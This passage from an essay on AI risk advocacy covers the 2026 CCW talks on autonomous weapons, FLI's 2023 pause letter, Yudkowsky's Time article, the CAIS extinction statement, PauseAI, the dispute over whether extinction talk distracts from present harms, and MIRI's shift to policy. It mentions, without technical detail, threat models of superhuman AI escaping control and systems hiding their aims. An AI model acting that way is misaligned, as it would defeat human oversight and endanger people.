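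The experts finished on 5 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called significantly watered down. Under it, armed forces should use such weapons only within a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Responsibility could not pass to a machine. The ICRC pointed out that the group had agreed on no prohibitions. It considered two essential, one on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and one on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which would have covered the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

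### The review conference of November 2026

Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to urge CCW members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Fewer had committed to a binding treaty. Partway through the Seventh Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98, but according to Jurist, a legal news service, that included states that were merely open to negotiating one.

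The United States argued for a document without legal force, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. American officials also said that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covered the weapons. Turkey had taken a similar position in September, when it told the expert group that the group's work should not become a step towards binding rules, according to a United Nations transcript.

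The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, backed by a clear majority, changed during the talks. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and bases part of his account on corridor conversations. By Thursday evening, objectors had put all the operative wording in square brackets, marking it as disputed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

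The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, is the closest published account of the adopted text. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. They must also agree on their report by consensus.

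| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

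The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, because the experts will now write an instrument and not just its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Diplomats told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). Tegmark called it "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another forum. That September, FLI had co-sponsored a meeting in New York with six governments, the ICRC and others to press for negotiations. FLI had thus kept working on weapons alongside its later campaigns about extinction.

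### Framing or the consensus rule

The consensus rule explains most of what happened in that final week. A large majority wanted negotiations, but the text's supporters weakened it each time they tried to satisfy Russia and the United States, which had also prevented agreement in 2021. Varella also describes members using the rule to hold up work on incendiary weapons, a subject unrelated to FLI's films.

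But the rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because today's leading military powers want them. The US National Security Strategy of 2025 promises American dominance in them, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Even governments that favour limits worry about restricting themselves while an enemy does not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain if both cooperated. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* treats this fear as a main obstacle to agreement.

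Framing probably had a smaller effect. An arms-race warning gives a government a reason to want its rivals bound by a treaty, but also a reason to build the weapons first. The humanitarian case let Russia answer that humanitarian law already applied, and the final mandate is largely about explaining that law. Still, it is hard to think of a message that would have persuaded Russia to accept the word "negotiate". No one can say how much of the growing support for a treaty came from FLI, the Campaign, the ICRC or the spread of drones in war.

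Governments could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out. It might still make the weapons disreputable, which would be a gain for the humanitarian campaigners, but it would do much less to prevent the arms race between major powers that the 2015 letter warned about.

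## The public turn to extinction and a pause in 2023

Between late March and the end of May 2023, the AI safety community took its fear of extinction to the general public. FLI asked AI companies to pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote an article in *Time* magazine demanding a worldwide shutdown, CAIS published a one-sentence statement on extinction, and a Dutch volunteer founded PauseAI.

### Why scientists began to speak

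OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. Yoshua Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and he found some. He recalled that within a month or two he grew increasingly impressed and began to realise that the best systems had largely mastered language. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed FLI's letter because of this unexpected acceleration, and probably would not have signed it a year earlier.

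Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 or more years away, but said "obviously, I no longer think that", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

In an interview that September, Max Tegmark of FLI said that company leaders and senior researchers had once talked of human-level AI as decades away but now talked of one or two years (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Anyone who accepted the new estimates had much less reason to rely on the slow-paced research programme of 2015.

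Other people had been worried for years but had kept quiet. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Tegmark spoke of "pent up anxiety" among people who did not want to look like Luddites. Both men were explaining why their own initiatives had been necessary, but the reception of Bostrom's book in 2014 supports their accounts. The new chatbots changed some minds and made it easier for people who already agreed to say so.

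Journalists had also become more receptive. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critical account of the coverage, describes early articles about copyright in AI-generated images and about students cheating with ChatGPT. It dates the change in tone to a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose about his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### FLI's pause letter

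FLI staff wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI released it about a week later, after someone had shared the text early on social media.

The six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on smaller systems could continue.

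The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI said in the FAQ that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not give a figure.

FLI defended the six-month term as too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the necessary regulation would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter also implied a longer halt, because it said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Six months was at best enough time for rival companies to start coordinating. FLI believed the companies would privately welcome a pause and kept going only because their competitors did.

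The whole letter, including its four questions, combines near-term and existential concerns, but its main text never uses the word "extinction". The Future of Life Institute cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper from the AI ethics community, to support the letter's opening claim about risk. It recommended policies that included watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

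This breadth did not persuade the AI ethics researchers who thought the letter distracted from present harms. FLI replied that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its work on the EU's AI Act and on autonomous weapons.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when it came out. The count reached 27,565 by 5 May and later stood at 31,810 on the Future of Life Institute's list. Besides Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Peter Asaro, who had long campaigned against killer robots. Three DeepMind researchers signed, but few others from the leading laboratories did.

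The early signature count was unreliable because pranksters had added other people's names. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader warned that the form did too little to prevent this. FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with everything in the letter, so the total is better evidence of unease about the pace of AI than of support for the pause it proposed.

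### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) said he respected those who had signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed that FLI was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". His colleague Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did sign.

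The disagreement was partly about which systems were dangerous. FLI's letter warned about AI that was becoming competitive with humans, while Yudkowsky was concerned about the superhuman AI that would come after it. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but in his view a failed attempt at superhuman AI would kill everyone. He argued in TIME that if people held the field even to the engineering standards for a bridge, they would shut it down the next day.

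He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would close the large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power allowed for training. They would lower the cap over time as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

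Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the safety community, also explained why he was addressing the public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they often answered "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to persuade people in the industry.

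Effective altruists argued at length over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped. On their forum, under a post of extracts titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter expected his article to fail, alienate people and damage the community's credibility with those who wanted both safety and progress. Another, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" because it risked nuclear war with China. Defenders answered that any serious treaty needs enforcement, and that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A critic replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

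Some commenters thought an extreme demand might make moderate ones more acceptable. Researchers on social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's militant wing does to its moderate wing. In the only test anyone on the forum reported, a commenter sent the article to four friends outside the community. The first two she described favoured safeguards or a drastic slowdown, though one of them found the article overwrought. Yudkowsky's demand reached a White House press briefing within days.

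### The CAIS statement

Krueger says he initiated the statement that CAIS published on 30 May. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific dangers and how to prevent them. FLI's letter had recommended a long list of policies two months earlier.

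The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause and raised the dangers of AI in four questions, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named extinction as the risk and requested no policy. In 2025, CAIS said it had meant to establish a consensus about risk, whereas FLI had been calling for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major laboratories. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed FLI's letter. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. No leader of Meta signed, nor did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or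 personal contact, which avoided FLI's problem with false names.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. He said many researchers wrongly believed that there were just "a handful of doomers", and that a public list would correct them. He also wanted to reach the public, which "deserves to know what the stakes are", he told ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said it was crucial to address harms people already felt.

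Altman had already called for regulation that month, telling the US Senate that the risks justified government intervention and supporting licences for makers of the most advanced models. He and two colleagues had also proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sceptics suspected that the companies wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That motive may explain some of the executives' signatures, but not those of the many academics, who had no company to protect.

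CNN and the *New York Times* led their reports with extinction. In *AI #14*, an issue of his weekly survey of AI news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that "no one laughed" this time when a reporter raised the subject at the White House.

### PauseAI takes the demand to governments

FLI's letter inspired PauseAI's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). ChatGPT had frightened the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, so much that he put his job on hold. He was crying every other day, and each goodbye to his parents or friends felt like it might be the last, Meaker reported in *Safety First* (2023).

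The group held its first protest on 23 May outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, choosing Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI (2023) claimed in the press release that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether readers would board a plane if half of its engineers gave those odds of a crash.

PauseAI agreed with FLI that competition prevented any company from stopping alone. FLI hoped a joint public promise would free the companies from this pressure, and wanted governments to step in only if that failed, but PauseAI thought companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause from the start. Since countries also had reasons not to go first, PauseAI wanted them to agree on a pause at an international summit.

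PauseAI also dropped the six-month term and asked for a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared", without saying who would decide when that was. The pause it demanded was therefore closer in length to Yudkowsky's, though its first press release contained nothing about airstrikes or a ceiling on computing power. In later proposals, PauseAI specified that the summit should produce a treaty.

PauseAI's main goal in 2023 was to persuade one government to host such a summit, according to its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*. Britain announced one within weeks of the Brussels protest. The timing alone is poor evidence that a few volunteers led to the announcement, since Hinton, Bengio and the company heads were warning governments in the same weeks.

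### What the organisers said when no pause came

No leading laboratory paused. Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) observed that development had sped up and that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". Nothing suggests that the letter caused the acceleration, since the success of ChatGPT had already given companies a strong commercial reason to hurry. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had made it normal to express deep fears about AI.

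Tegmark described his aims in much the same way. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people "feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down. By that measure he was "overwhelmed" by the letter's success, and he mentioned Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions.

Statements by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at the time only partly support this account. In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, FLI wrote that "the central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. It also said that the letter had given voice to widespread concern and could help to channel political will. FLI was therefore pursuing public debate from the beginning, but Tegmark's later emphasis on it also makes the failure of the main request easier to accept.

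The AI safety community continued to disagree about the request for a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of the arguments, listed the main disputes as whether a pause could work, whether it would do good or harm, and when it should begin and end. Many of the debaters had signed FLI's letter, but by then they were discussing much more detailed plans, in which governments would monitor high-performance chips and ban their export to countries that refused to take part.

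The dispute also involved a choice of allies. In the days after the *Time* article, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had described two strategies. The community could speed up safety research and stay friendly with the big AI companies, or it could get governments to slow AI down and accept that people at those companies would be angry. The commenter thought public alarm was the most plausible way to slow AI, but feared that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would be harder to alarm the next time.

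FLI's position had hardened by the letter's first anniversary. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "revealed beyond all doubt" that they put speed and competitive advantage first, so lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. Yet he described the danger in more familiar terms than the letter had. His list of risks began with misinformation and digital impersonation, went on to mass automation, biological and chemical weapons and the concentration of power, and did not mention extinction. His example of harm that companies could cause without legal consequences was deepfake pornography, which FLI had started campaigning against two months earlier.

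## The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms

On 31 March 2023, three days after FLI's pause letter came out, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) published a critical reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous to distract people with a fantasy of AI paradise or apocalypse.

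The four researchers accused FLI of ignoring three existing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build products that enrich a few people, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This was partly unfair, because FLI's letter had asked about machine-made propaganda, and its proposal for watermarks, which the researchers welcomed, addressed synthetic media. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or copied data.

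They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to software. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products do. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

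### Why one warning might displace another

Critics who say extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms need to explain why, since the warnings could instead make people worry more about AI in general, including those harms. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, offers one of the fullest explanations. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist multiplies the chance of extinction by the value of all the generations who would never be born. Even if the chance is only 1%, the product is larger than any harm confined to people alive now, including violations of their rights. Loi and his co-authors accept that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but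 they doubt this will happen while longtermists use a method that always ranks extinction first.

This is a serious objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. The MIRI researchers who expected human-level AI within about a decade had reason to fear for people already alive, so their concern did not depend on calculations about future generations.

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* gave more practical reasons in an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply). They argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race, attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs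 this and similar arguments and finds most of them unsupported. Uuk works for FLI and so has a stake in the answer.

"Distraction" can therefore mean that warnings of extinction lower public concern about present harms, push those harms out of the news, absorb money and researchers, or use up lawmakers' time. The warnings might also help AI companies, whether or not they have any of these effects.

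### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

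One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

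Compared with the control group, the existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted figures account for the study's many tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

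| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

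If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those clearly differs from zero. The negative one, the May result for impact, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in June. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

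The simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses, has therefore failed its main test. But participants read five headlines once and answered in the same survey, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas distraction means neglecting one danger for another. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking questions and a petition in the project, but their article relies on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

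The experiments also tested members of the public, not the editors, grant-makers and legislators who allocate news coverage, funding and legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle how institutions behave.

### Press attention and online searches

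Extinction has been a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks featured in 7.2%. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, featured in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%. An article could fall into more than one category.

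These figures rule out the possibility that extinction dominated the news for long. It may still have displaced other subjects for a few weeks in spring 2023, which would be hard to see in the figures because Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of coverage. They also counted a front-page story the same as a brief item on an inside page.

In late 2023, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Google searches before, during and after that spring's burst of coverage. Searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed level or rose, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. The analysis's author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety community than to its critics.

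The paper also tried to estimate cause and effect with a statistical model. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which the paper conceded was false. Bender, for example, was in the news partly because she was criticising the extinction warnings. Those warnings may have distracted from copyright, but the evidence for and against the charge is weak.

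### Money and researchers

The same analysis covered grants from two foundations that support AI ethics groups. In August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Ford also renewed its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute at a higher yearly rate. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

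So the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, and they may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings began. A list of grants also cannot show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Loi and colleagues complain that longtermist causes receive "outsized resources". An unequal division of money would be a problem for the ethics community, but it would not prove that longtermist causes took money from work on present harms, because some donors who pay for research on extinction might never have paid for research on discrimination. Testing that claim would require finding out what those donors would have funded instead.

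Research on present harms has continued alongside safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as mixed. Because their safety category includes work on making ordinary systems reliable, far fewer than 2,874 of the papers concern extinction. They also left out preprints, where much safety research usually appears.

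### Lawmakers' time

The charge matters most for lawmakers, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller systems. Both examples suggest that politicians had not forgotten present harms, though Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction warnings could cause some distraction.

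Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Leaving those problems to them was reasonable only if they addressed them.

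Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Looking for behind-the-scenes influence, Loi and colleagues report for AlgorithmWatch that a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums. This shows that the safety community had access to an important office, but it doesn't show that Heinrich neglected any present harm as a result.

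Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because the safety and ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts despite being generally unwilling to work together. Others, including Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) in *AI going rogue?*, still argue that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of present harms.

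A proper test of the distraction charge would compare how legislators and their staff divided their time before and after spring 2023. Lists of laws and summits are a poor substitute, because a government can mention many dangers in a document but enforce rules against very few.

### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives avoided regulation by exaggerating a future danger until present ones looked small and only the companies seemed able to manage the future one. He compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and chose a different way to avoid regulation, answering evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his main example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated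 the CAIS statement in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for American AI companies seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motive from who stood to gain, and cites no internal document or witness. He also overstates the companies' part in the warnings. He treats the pause letter as an appeal by executives, but FLI's staff wrote it and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. He attributes the CAIS statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not initiate it. Von der Leyen's speech shows that the extinction warnings had reached the top of the Commission, but her later position on the AI Act could have had many other causes, including ordinary lobbying about costs.

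The claim that companies benefit, whatever their motives, is easier to defend. Loi and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction poses little threat to investors' returns, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool, by contrast, costs money now. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and co-authors, who are friendly to both the ethics and safety communities, accept that talk of existential risk helps companies influence regulation, recruit staff and attract investment. They think well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. They also report that some people in the ethics community want the safety community to admit this.

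Swoboda and colleagues answer that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and that the success of ChatGPT explains the boom more simply than fear does. They also think frightening the public would be risky for a company, since voters may then demand stricter rules. As evidence that companies do not advertise danger, they cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. That accusation fits the critics' view about as well, because a company might gladly discuss extinction in general while trying to hide its own safety failures.

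Whether an extinction warning serves AI companies depends largely on the remedy attached to it. The CAIS statement requested no policy, so it let executives appear responsible without giving anything up. PauseAI and Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the companies' main work, and it is hard to see how that would serve the companies. Nobody has measured whether extinction warnings raise a company's value or reduce its legal liability. Even if they do, that would not show whether the danger is real.

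### The false binary and joint work

Thorburn and co-authors object to the picture of two camps competing for attention. People disagree separately about whether AI might escape control, whether recent progress is a real leap, whether machines will soon do most jobs, and whether companies profit from alarm. Many combine these views in ways that fit neither camp, and the political left and right are each divided over uncontrollable AI. Thorburn and co-authors fear that if everyone has to join one side, political division will make it harder to respond to AI, as it did with climate change and Covid-19.

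Some writers have tried to link present harms to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms can worsen other threats to humanity's survival, even if nobody builds an uncontrollable machine. Loi and colleagues, though critical of longtermism, describe a similar path in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with existential threats. On this view, people worried about extinction have their own reason to oppose discriminatory or manipulative AI.

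The two communities have also cooperated in some practical ways. In 2023, researchers from both held informal meetings alongside conferences, including the main one on fairness and accountability, and Stanford hosted a workshop on the social side of AI safety. That October, FLI and Encode published their joint letter on current and emerging risks. A newer professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has both concerns in its name.

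In their papers, AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly ignore each other's field, and open hostility is rare. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far they engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage substantially. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

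Ethics and safety researchers mostly collaborate within their own communities, even when they work on similar problems. Ethics researchers want to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and safety researchers want to know whether a system is hiding its aims, so both study how AI systems reach their outputs. Yet Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. If a small number of authors lost interest, most of those links would disappear.

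## Campaigns to ban superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Critics in the AI ethics community complained that the public heard too much about extinction, but two safety groups, MIRI in 2023 and ControlAI in 2024, changed course because they had decided that politicians were told far too little about it. Both thought that most of the movement played down the danger to lawmakers, and that lawmakers would never stop anyone from building superintelligence unless they knew what the people briefing them really feared.

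### MIRI's turn from research to the public

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave two reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of technical research. MIRI thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction. It also had "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act, because more people, including policymakers, had been discussing the danger since ChatGPT's release.

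MIRI seems to have lost confidence in research before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its alignment research while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022. The interest ChatGPT caused then gave MIRI something else to try.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that it wanted to convince the major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI expected the usual political process to turn most bills into ineffective compromises. It argued that legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that a smarter-than-human system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, "including their children". As a smaller first step, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing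 power and procedures for halting development if they later chose to.

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on sounding strange. She gave three reasons for ignoring this advice. Other organisations were already trying compromise, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public. Audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI wanted such drastic measures that only the full argument could justify them. Duleba accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it.

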